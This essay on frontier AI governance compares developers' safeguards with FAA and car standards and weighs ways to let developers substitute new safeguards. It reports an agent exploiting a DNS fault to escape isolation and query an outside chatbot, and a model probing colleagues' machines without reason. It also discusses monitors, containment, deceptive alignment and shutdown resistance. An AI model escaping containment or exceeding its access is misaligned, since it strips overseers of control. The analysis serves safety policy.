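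Congress ordered a rewrite in 2013, and the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) set performance-based standards that took effect in August 2017. For example, the FAA condensed 32 rules on instruments and equipment into one, which broadly requires conspicuous markings that clearly show what each instrument does. It also tightened some requirements. According to the FAA's *Part 23 Press Conference*, the rewrite added standards to address loss of control, the leading cause of fatal accidents in general aviation.

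A designer must still show how it will achieve each result, through what the FAA calls a means of compliance. The designer can use one from ASTM International, a standards organisation, or from the FAA's earlier rules, or propose a new one. Companies could therefore keep using the old method, but they no longer needed an exception to use a better one.

In practice, applicants were slow to gain this freedom. *Aviation Certification* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that one applicant had waited two years for the FAA to fully approve its means of compliance. The FAA accepted a first set of ASTM standards in 2018 but did not rule on any others until September 2020, although ASTM issued four updates in that time. Staff at one office said an applicant had produced ten times as much documentation as under the old rules. By July 2020 the FAA had approved 11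 modifications to existing aircraft under the new rules, but no entirely new design.

Some reviewers worried that they could no longer tell whether a design was as safe as before, because they had no detailed requirements to compare it with. Some FAA staff and company representatives therefore also checked designs against the old rules, in case a proposal had missed something important. This was reasonable, since the old rules drew on decades of experience, but it meant that reviewers could still apply them after the FAA had removed them from the regulations.

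The later results are better. In 2022 the FAA published a guide for reviewers and a table linking each rule to the relevant ASTM standards. In March 2025 it told GAO that approval times under the new rules had fallen, and that it had issued no special conditions or exemptions for aircraft approved under them. The lack of exemptions is weak evidence about innovation, because manufacturers seldom need exemptions from rules that rarely prescribe a method. The faster approvals are more encouraging, but reviewers may only have recovered from a slow start.

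There is some evidence of new safety equipment. The FAA approved electronic cockpit displays that can replace vacuum-driven instruments, which are more likely to fail and, when they do, can leave a pilot in cloud unable to tell where the horizon is. A company developing a vertical-takeoff aircraft told GAO that it would have sought its first approval abroad without the new rules. These examples suggest that the rewrite helped, though they don't show that the old rules would have kept the displays out. Too few aircraft approved under the new rules are in service yet to tell whether the rewrite made flying safer.

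### What carries over to frontier AI

These industries change much more slowly than AI. The first company frameworks for frontier models date from 2023, so a delay as long as the one for headlamps would be longer than the frameworks have existed. Even the two-year wait that one aircraft designer faced could span several generations of models. AI standards may be easier to revise, since a developer can replace software faster than a carmaker can retool a factory. But the FAA's reviews fell behind even after it had replaced its rules, largely because it was short of staff and guidance. The EU's AI Office also has few staff, so it could have the same trouble with a flexible code.

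Losing a single experiment matters more when there are few developers, as there are in frontier AI. Suppose each company has a 20% chance of trying a particular alternative safeguard, independently of the others, and a standard cuts that chance to 10%. With 100 companies, somebody will almost certainly try it either way. With five, the probability that at least one does falls from 67% to 41%. The surveys of manufacturers measure average effects across many companies, so they would not detect this problem. A regulator can get to know the methods of a few companies, which the FAA could not do with every firm that modifies small aircraft. But a few companies can also more easily agree to hold back, as the German car makers did over diesel exhaust.

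AI regulators have less to measure than car and aircraft regulators do. NHTSA could not count the crashes that better headlamps would prevent, but it could measure on a test track how much glare reached another driver. The FAA will eventually be able to compare accident rates. Simulated attacks on AI safeguards are a much rougher proxy for real harm. An outcome rule for AI therefore depends more on the choice of test than the aircraft rules do, and a poor choice could exclude good safeguards, as the old headlamp standard did.

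The largest difference is that AI may cause severe harm before it causes frequent harm. DePuy could recall its metal hips after surgeons saw them failing, although many patients had already been injured. Aviation regulators learn from every crash. A safeguard against a biological attack might fail only once, and by then it would be too late to learn from the failure. This is a strong reason to keep an existing safeguard in place while testing a new one.

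The FAA precedent is a weaker argument for assuming that existing AI safeguards work. The old rules that FAA reviewers applied to new aircraft were based on designs that had flown for decades. AI developers' current output filters have been in use for only a few years, and nobody has seen how they perform against the catastrophes they are meant to prevent.

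## Whether developers' safeguards have become more alike, and what that costs

The leading AI developers now use broadly the same kinds of safeguards, though some companies' are far stronger than others'. Much of this similarity began before the shared frameworks existed or had other causes, such as published research and low cost. The changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026 also owed more to accidents, competition and the companies' own policies than to the frameworks. But similarity can be dangerous whatever its cause, because safeguards with the same weaknesses can all fail at once.

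### What the leading developers use

The table compares three developers. The Anthropic column draws on the July version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on its *Risk Report* (2026). The OpenAI column draws on the company's April 2025 framework and on the August 2026 controls described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The Google DeepMind column draws on the description of the company's February 2025 framework in *All the labs AI safety plans*.

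| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking misuse | Classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers | Refusals that withstand attack, plus human and automated monitoring of use | Training to refuse, plus detection and filtering of misuse |
| Restricting access | Exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users only | Risky capabilities for trusted users only | General release only after a company council approves the safety argument |
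| Monitoring the model's thinking | Monitors that read internal activity | Monitors that read written reasoning and internal activity | Monitors that read written reasoning, with more left to future work |
| Protecting weights | Controls against thieves not backed by a state | Several layers of security, with checks on everyone who seeks access | Security levels from a published scale |
| Containing models | Isolated environments and classifiers that block actions | A halt if staff cannot clear an alert within 30 minutes | A possible pause if safeguards fall short |

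The companies are most alike in how they prevent misuse. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes their basic plan as using classifiers to block bad outputs, and predicts that this plan will stay much the same. It describes weight theft and misaligned models as larger problems that the companies are much less on track to handle.

Meta and xAI have promised similar protections. Meta's 2025 framework includes misuse filtering and staged release, and xAI's first draft, from the same year, includes refusal training and filters. The xAI draft also lists circuit breakers, which interrupt the internal activity that leads to a dangerous answer.

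Other measures differ more between companies. OpenAI's halt has a time limit, while the other two companies' policies have none. Anthropic is funding "moonshot" security projects to explore possibly unconventional defences against the best-equipped attackers. None of the three frameworks relies mainly on removing material from training data. OpenAI did remove some weapons-related material from the training data of its open gpt-oss models in 2025, but developers cannot rely on output filters for open models anyway.

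Safeguards of the same kind can also differ greatly in strength. When FAR.AI attacked four developers' models under identical conditions, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held up, while Google's and xAI's could be broken with few resources, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

Anthropic and Google have become more alike in what they decline to promise on weight security. Both refer to a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, whose fourth level should stop theft by most states. In its 2025 framework, Google recommended that level to the whole industry for models that can fully automate AI research, but said that its own adoption of such measures might depend on what others did. Anthropic took a similar position in 2026. Companies also have a weak record of keeping the promises they have made. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that companies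 had done most to fulfil their earlier voluntary commitments on marking AI-generated content and least to fulfil those on weight security.

The order of events suggests that the EU's Code of Practice recorded the common approach to misuse more than it created it. Anthropic's policy history (2026) includes an October 2024 plan for four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The final Code, which lists filters and staged access among its examples, appeared nine months later. Anthropic had also said it hoped other companies would draw on its policy, so that policy may have caused some of the similarity that people attribute to shared frameworks.

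### What reviews of company frameworks found

Companies' written commitments differ more than the table suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

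A hypothetical company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, 20 points above Anthropic. If all twelve had made the same commitments, this composite would score no higher than any of them, so different companies are evidently ahead on different criteria.

The gap between the composite and the median company varies by subject. On governance, the composite scores 75% and the median company 20%, compared with 39% and 17% on risk analysis. The gap on risk analysis is smaller largely because no company does well, so it is weak evidence that the companies agree on a good method. On loss of control, Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks typically describe open research directions instead of safeguards. Developers therefore have little common practice to depart from in this area, and they have much to gain from trying different methods.

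The scores measure only whether a commitment appears in a policy, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. Public scores also give companies a reason to copy whatever earns marks. That would be welcome for governance, where most companies lack basics such as an executive responsible for risk, but less so if companies began choosing safeguards to raise their scores.

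For the Future of Life Institute's broader Summer 2026 index, seven independent experts graded nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported that Anthropic led in five of the six domains. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that the industry as a whole was failing to address "existential" threats. These grades are better evidence of which companies take safety seriously than of how similar they are, since two companies can earn the same grade with different safeguards.

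### Anthropic's revised policy

Three changes in 2026 offer a more direct test of whether shared frameworks affect what developers do. First, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, which implied that it would pause if it could not. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the existing protections against weapons misuse but now only recommends protection against theft by states.

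Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". On this account, Anthropic weakened its promise because no shared framework bound its rivals tightly enough. The EU Code, which most of them had signed, lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Code did not guarantee that others would match Anthropic's safeguards.

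In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because crossing one triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. They at first criticised the change but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adding its new reports on risk. Companies' frameworks could then become more alike by becoming weaker.

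The rewrite also gives some support to the fear that detailed standards obstruct better methods. Anthropic now calls it "overly rigid" to list the controls that future models will need, and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. This shift began in October 2024, when it stopped specifying some safeguards and instead specified the results they should achieve. But Anthropic had written those lists itself, so it could drop them without the permission it would have needed under a shared framework.

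A new promise by Anthropic could make developers' safeguards more alike. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to meet or exceed its performance, though it might not delay a release to do so. Because the promise concerns performance, Anthropic could keep it with a different method, but copying the rival's method will often be quicker. A rival that knows its safeguard works also has little to lose by explaining it.

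Anthropic and OpenAI have also found a way to limit how far legal standards shape their own policies, by writing separate documents for regulators. Anthropic says it addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets that law and the EU Code, and cites common standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The company's Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing severe risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. This division probably leaves the companies freer to revise their own policies, but their safeguards must still meet the legal requirements.

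### OpenAI's containment and Anthropic's new monitors

OpenAI tightened its containment of unreleased models in August 2026. It expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, added classifiers that read the models' internal activity, and used automated investigators to examine suspicious behaviour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the system halts the process. eWeek wrote that the measures carried a "substantial safety overhead". In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that frontier training now ran without live internet access, and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

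The most likely cause is the attack on Hugging Face in July, a few weeks before the first of these changes. OpenAI's policy also called for stronger safeguards at the "Critical" level, and Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (2026) quoted the company's promise to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate ones. The White House accord, which calls for companies to keep their models from hacking other systems, came too late to explain the August changes, but it may have influenced the later ones.

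The EU Code could have contributed, since its list of security measures already included running models in isolated environments. But OpenAI had signed the Code before the attack, so the Code alone had not produced strong enough containment. There is also no sign that the Code hindered OpenAI, which was adding safeguards and not replacing any.

Anthropic's newest monitors are a better test, because they use a less familiar method. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are now the basis of monitors the company runs in production. His team had found it difficult to fully explain how models work, and was turning to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months.

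No shared framework required this method, though Anthropic's own policy encouraged it by promising that assessments of highly capable models would make meaningful use of interpretability. The shared frameworks did not prevent it either, which is some evidence that developers still experiment, but weaker evidence that they would replace existing safeguards. Lindsey's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so Anthropic has good reason to keep its existing classifiers regardless of the EU Code. The case would be harder if the new monitors clearly outperformed a familiar safeguard and Anthropic wanted to remove it.

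### Other reasons for similarity

Developers were copying one another's methods before anyone wrote a frontier safety framework. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kinds they rate highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, six years before the first framework. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls it a default part of training language models. Dung and Mai point out there that it is only moderately expensive and makes models more helpful, so companies would want it even if they cared little about catastrophe.

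Published research may also explain more recent similarities. Early in 2026, Anthropic described a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and OpenAI added similar classifiers in August. OpenAI may have developed its own independently, and researchers had known about such tools for years. Either way, neither company needed a standard to require these classifiers before it used them.

People also carry methods between companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Jan Leike worked on alignment at DeepMind, helped lead that work at OpenAI, and joined Anthropic in 2024. Researchers who move usually can't share confidential details, but they can still use their judgment of what works.

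Recruits can influence a rival company even if they never worked there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic as the leader, and he doesn't say which practices spread this way. If he is right, though, competition for staff rewards a company for having different practices and then makes its rivals more like it.

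These causes make it hard to blame shared frameworks for the similarity seen so far, but frameworks could make it last longer. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard built entirely from defences that developers already use. This is a sensible way to raise standards at the weakest companies, because nobody can call the measures impractical. But if regulators adopted such a list without allowing substitutes, companies would have to keep methods they had chosen for being cheap or familiar.

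### An illustration of shared failure

Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, a figure invented for illustration. If the correlation between their failures is 0, one failing makes the other no more likely to fail, and if it is 1, they always fail together. If the correlation is c, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 + c × 0.1 × 0.9.

One company could use both safeguards in layers, so that harm occurs only if both fail. Alternatively, two companies could use one each.

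| Correlation | One company uses both: chance of harm | Two companies use one each: chance that at least one fails | Two companies use one each: chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A company reduces its risk by using different kinds of safeguards. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, adding the second cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 1%. The second adds expense without reducing the risk if the two always fail together.

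When two companies use different safeguards, it is less likely that both fail but more likely that at least one does. The average number of failures doesn't change. Each company still has a 10% chance of failure, so on average 0.2 companies fail, however correlated their failures are.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse two failures are than one. If one failure causes harm of 100 and two cause 200, the expected harm is 20 however similar the safeguards are. If two simultaneous failures cause 300, because customers have no safe model to switch to and the companies cannot help each other recover, the expected harm is 21 with independent safeguards and 30 with identical ones. But if two failures do no more harm than one, for example because a terrorist needs only one model to start a pandemic, the expected harm is 19 with independent safeguards and 10 with identical ones.

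In that last case, the best arrangement is for both companies to use both safeguards. If the two safeguards fail independently of each other, the chance of harm falls to 1%, even if each one always fails at both companies together. So a framework that persuades every developer to combine several different safeguards can make companies more alike and still reduce the danger.

Developers usually don't know in advance which safeguards are best, and variety between companies can help them find out. Bengio and colleagues observe that differences among company frameworks make coordination and standardisation harder, but "may also reveal which approaches prove most effective over time". Suppose one of the two safeguards fails 5% of the time and the other 15%, and nobody knows which is which. If both companies pick the same one at random and stay with it, their failure rate will be 10% on average.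 If they pick different ones, the average is also 10% at first, but after comparing results both can switch to the better safeguard, which lowers the rate to 5%.

By the usual statistical standards, telling these two apart takes about 140 trials of each. Developers can easily run that many simulated attacks, provided they test in the same way and share their results. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. Without one, developers face the drawbacks of using different safeguards but learn little from the differences. A common test could therefore make experiments more valuable, even if a common list of safeguards led developers to run fewer of them.

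### Research on which methods fail together

The correlation between safeguards is hard to measure, particularly when an attacker can study them. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can defeat several layers by designing an attack to break each one. Layers also work less well together if they use the same evidence. An output filter and a monitor of written reasoning both read text, so a model that had learned to write innocent-looking text might get past both. A monitor of the model's internal activity might still catch it, so one is worth adding even if it is less accurate on its own.

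Dung and Mai studied a related question for methods of making models safe in the first place. They asked which of seven conditions could cause each of seven methods to fail:

- companies are unwilling or unable to pay the method's cost
- models become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps
- models learn early to fake good behaviour
- AI systems collude
- training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general
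- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- models apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations

Their table gives these counts:

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers against written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
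| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks among weaker AIs and train a stronger one on the results | 2 | 0 |

The three cheapest methods, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, are all vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent safeguards would provide. Debate and representation engineering are a better combination because only the last condition listed threatens both. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model or that the two methods are compatible.

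These counts are a rough guide, since Dung and Mai reached them by reasoning, not experiment, and call the analysis exploratory. The counts treat every condition as equally likely and equally serious. In the table, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. They also leave out filters and monitoring, which companies mostly rely on against misuse, so their results can't be used to estimate the correlation in the calculation above.

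The pattern is still worrying, because one of the main reasons developers choose the same methods is that these methods take little work and do little to reduce a model's capabilities. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share few weaknesses with them, but Scientist AI would probably produce less capable models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a great deal of human work. Private companies are unlikely to accept these drawbacks while they fear falling behind. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop such methods instead.

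They also see value in keeping methods in reserve. If leading models began to resist being shut down, for instance, a developer would benefit from another training method that made this less likely. The developer could switch only if somebody had already done the research, perhaps years before any company had a commercial reason to use the method.

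## Ways to let developers depart from a common standard

A common standard can name familiar safeguards and still let developers use others. The EU's Code accepts substitutes for its security measures. OpenAI is working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. California will designate private organisations to assess AI risks using methods they propose. Any of these arrangements could help a developer that has a better safeguard, but also one that only wants to spend less on protection. When the harm is rare, reviewers may struggle to tell these developers apart.

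| Design | Who applies | What the applicant must show | Who decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence clause | A developer that wants to replace a named measure | The substitute achieves the same objective | The regulator, sometimes after the change | A weak substitute passes, or a sound one cannot prove itself |
| Safety case | A developer, for a model or a stage of its development | The whole arrangement is acceptably safe | Company leaders or a regulator | The argument overlooks a way for harm to occur |
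| Supervised trial | A developer with a promising but unproven safeguard | The trial is safe and easy to reverse | The supervisor of the trial | The trial includes too few serious attacks |
| Revision or expiry | Anyone who wants a requirement changed or kept | The requirement is outdated, or still useful | The body that wrote it | Revision comes too late, or protection lapses |
| Competing verifiers | A verifier seeks a licence, and a developer chooses a verifier | The verifier is competent, and the developer meets its standards | The government licenses and the verifier certifies | Developers choose the most lenient verifier |

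### Equivalence clauses

Under an equivalence clause, the developer normally has to prove that its safeguard is equivalent to the standard one. This is a sensible default, because the developer knows its safeguard best and benefits from the change. But it also means that the developer's case tends to fail when there is little evidence.

Suppose an output filter lets through 2% of simulated attacks, and a developer may replace it with reduced training data if the developer can show, by the usual statistical standards, that the new failure rate is at most one percentage point higher. If testers run 1,000 attacks on each safeguard, a substitute exactly as good as the filter would pass only about 36% of the time, because chance alone can produce differences of nearly one percentage point.

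A second rule would let the developer switch unless the regulator can show that the substitute is worse. With the same 1,000 attacks, the regulator would fail to show this about 70% of the time for a substitute that fails 3% of the time, 50% more often than the filter. With 3,100 attacks on each, the good substitute would pass 80% of the time under the first rule, and the regulator would fail to show that the bad one is worse 29% of the time under the second.

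A smaller margin requires more attacks. If the regulator allowed a difference of only half a point, the good substitute would need about 12,300 attacks on each safeguard to have the same 80% chance. No test could satisfy a regulator that demanded proof of exactly equal protection.

Average failure rates can also mislead, because attackers choose their methods. A model that never learned about a pathogen can still read research papers that a user gives it. Suppose the substitute fails against half of the attacks that use such papers and 0.1% of the others. If attacks with papers make up 3% of the test, the substitute's average failure rate is about 1.6%, which is lower than the filter's 2%. Yet an attacker who uploads papers would succeed half the time. Reviewers should therefore compare safeguards on each kind of attack, and give most weight to the kinds a determined attacker would choose.

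Small losses can also add up over several substitutions, as they can when medical devices are cleared because they are similar to earlier ones. If each new safeguard is allowed a failure rate one percentage point higher than the last, five permitted replacements could raise the rate from 2% to 7%. The regulator can prevent this by comparing every substitute with the original safeguard, or with the best one so far.

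### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer argues that its whole arrangement is safe enough. This suits an unfamiliar safeguard with no close counterpart, because the developer doesn't have to show that one safeguard matches another.

In this invented example, a developer wants to switch off the output filter on a closed model trained on reduced data. Its main claim is that the model would not meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. It makes three supporting claims:

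| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the dangerous knowledge | Experts question a version that never refuses and learn nothing useful | Dangerous passages survived the cleaning of the data |
| Users cannot put the knowledge back | The developer does not let customers train the model further | A user uploads research papers and asks the model to combine them |
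| The developer would notice a failure in time | Monitors check conversations, and staff can restore the filter within an hour | An attacker gets the necessary help before then |

A reviewer should object to the second claim. The developer could then propose a smaller change that would be much easier to defend, keeping the filter for customers who upload files or let the model search the web and switching it off for everyone else.

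The structure also lets a reviewer work out how doubts combine. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of the first two claims and the doubts are independent, there is an 81% chance that both are true. If monitoring would catch half of the remaining failures in time, the chance of avoiding harm rises to about 90%. The developer might therefore gain more from better monitoring than from another round of tests on the training data.

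OpenAI moved towards this approach on 28 September 2026, when it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the complexity that comes with new levels of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

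Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the document. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on the model's alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse.

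The obvious weakness is that the company judges its own argument. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their criticism could expose a weak safety case, but it would not carry a regulator's power to reject one.

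An incident on 20 September shows how a safety case can overlook something. An agent training on a search task found a fault in the settings of the DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI had tightened its isolation a month earlier. 日本時事新聞 reported that the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. A safety case that relied on isolation alone would have been wrong, while one that also relied on monitoring as a backstop would have been right about detection but would have overestimated how quickly staff would act.

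### Supervised trials

A developer can gather evidence for a safety case by running the new safeguard beside the old one. The easiest way is to replay past incidents. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal deployments in which a model had misbehaved, using a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found a resource missing and began exploring other live machines, including some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. Such replays are safe and quick, but they test the monitor mainly on the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

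The next step is a trial on live traffic. If the new safeguard were reduced training data, the developer would keep the filter on and have experts examine whatever it blocked. Any dangerous answers they found would be ones the new safeguard had let through. If they found very few, the developer could switch the filter off for a small group of customers, and later for everyone.

However, live trials provide little evidence of how well a safeguard stops the worst attacks, because these are rare. Suppose one conversation in a million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. A trial covering ten million conversations would include about ten such attempts. If the new safeguard stopped all ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The developer would therefore still need hired attackers to test the safeguard.

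The supervisor could be the company's board, an outside evaluator or a regulator. Before the trial starts, the supervisor should decide how long it will last, what result would justify replacing the old safeguard, and what would end the trial early. If no result is set for replacing the old safeguard, a cautious company may keep paying for both indefinitely. A company that has already told investors about the savings may explain away bad results unless the conditions for ending the trial were set in advance. The supervisor should also keep secret which customers don't have the filter, because attackers will otherwise try to join that group.

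The EU's AI Act lets companies test AI systems in regulatory sandboxes under an authority's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith does not face administrative fines for breaching the Act, though it remains liable for damage to others. This is roughly the protection an innovator needs during a trial. But sandboxes are run mainly by national authorities and suit products built for particular uses, whereas the AI Office supervises frontier models. A developer that wanted to switch off a filter in a sandbox would probably need the AI Office's agreement too.

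### Revision and expiry

Trials and safety cases help one developer at a time. If a safeguard turns out to work better than the standard one, the standard should change so that other developers do not have to repeat the argument for it.

The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, while Hassabis suggests that an American body update its tests every quarter at first. If a requirement becomes outdated at a random moment, the average wait for the next review is a year on the European schedule and about six weeks on the American one. The European wait could be shorter, because the AI Office can propose formal updates sooner if technology or risks change. Updating a test also differs from updating the Code. A standards body can replace a benchmark that every model gets top marks on and leave companies' duties unchanged, whereas a change to the Code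 may alter what companies must do, and signatories must decide whether to accept it.

Frontier safety policies can become outdated quickly. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them, sixteen months after it had published Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), urged American states to converge on similar safeguards but added that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

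A standard that is revised every quarter can change before a developer has finished testing a new safeguard. A standards body could reduce this problem by keeping the objectives stable while it updates the tests, and by letting a developer that has started a trial finish it under the old version. It should make an exception if someone discovers a serious flaw in that version.

An expiry date is a stronger measure than scheduled reviews, which leave an outdated requirement in place if nobody acts. But an expiry date also ends a useful requirement if nobody renews it, which is dangerous when the responsible office is short of staff or when companies can lobby for delay until the deadline passes.

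A safer version would let the required method expire but keep the objective. Suppose a standard requires human-readable reasoning so that monitors can detect harmful plans. The requirement for readable text could lapse after two years unless the standards body renewed it, while the duty to detect harmful plans continued. A developer could then switch to a monitor that reads the model's internal activity, but would still need a monitor. If the body could not yet test how well each type of monitor detects harmful plans, it should renew the requirement for readable text.

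### Competing private verifiers

A sole reviewer can block a good safeguard because its staff do not understand it. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose letting developers choose among government-licensed private regulators. Governments would set the outcomes, and the regulators would find ways of achieving them. Developers would have to hire a regulator but could switch later. The scheme would regulate Anthropic, which Clark co-founded.

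In one of their examples, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition systems work equally well for different groups of people. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels similar to juries. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts. A company with an unusual system could look for a regulator whose methods suit it, though it might lose access to countries that don't accept that regulator.

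The main objection is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much protection they provide, because the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any that missed the required outcomes. This is convincing for self-driving cars, where a government can count accidents, but less so for biological weapons. For those, they would have an expert group judge whether a company that tests models by attacking them gives "high confidence" that the models are not vulnerable. The group would face the same difficulty as the AI Office does with an unfamiliar substitute, but it would only have to assess a few testing companies instead of every safeguard.

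Hadfield and Clark also recognise that the threat of revoking a regulator's licence works only if developers can move to another regulator, and suggest that governments might limit each regulator's market share. Frontier AI may have too few developers for this to work. With six developers and three private regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one could cost it half its income. The government might also hesitate to close a regulator that oversees a third of the industry.

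Dean Ball builds on their idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, but would make participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would write standards and audit each developer once a year. In return, participating developers would gain protection from tort claims, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's internal use of a model, so it would probably not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

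Ball proposes to deter leniency by making developers share the consequences. If the commission revoked a body's licence for negligence, every company that body had certified would lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid bodies known to be lax. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct.

It could also discourage alternative safeguards. Suppose a private body certifies four developers, and one asks to replace its output filter with reduced training data. All four could lose their protection if the change goes badly, but only the developer that asked gains if it goes well, so the other three have good reason to press the body to refuse. Ball suggests that different kinds of developers could have their own private bodies. This would help, because developers of open models, for example, would at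 least be judging safeguards they might use themselves.

California has adopted a much weaker version. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on 1 January. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, which leaves room for a verifier that specialises in unfamiliar safeguards. But the agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, which may favour applicants with conventional methods.

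Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. OpenAI endorsed both bills, although Lehane wrote that the company would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally.

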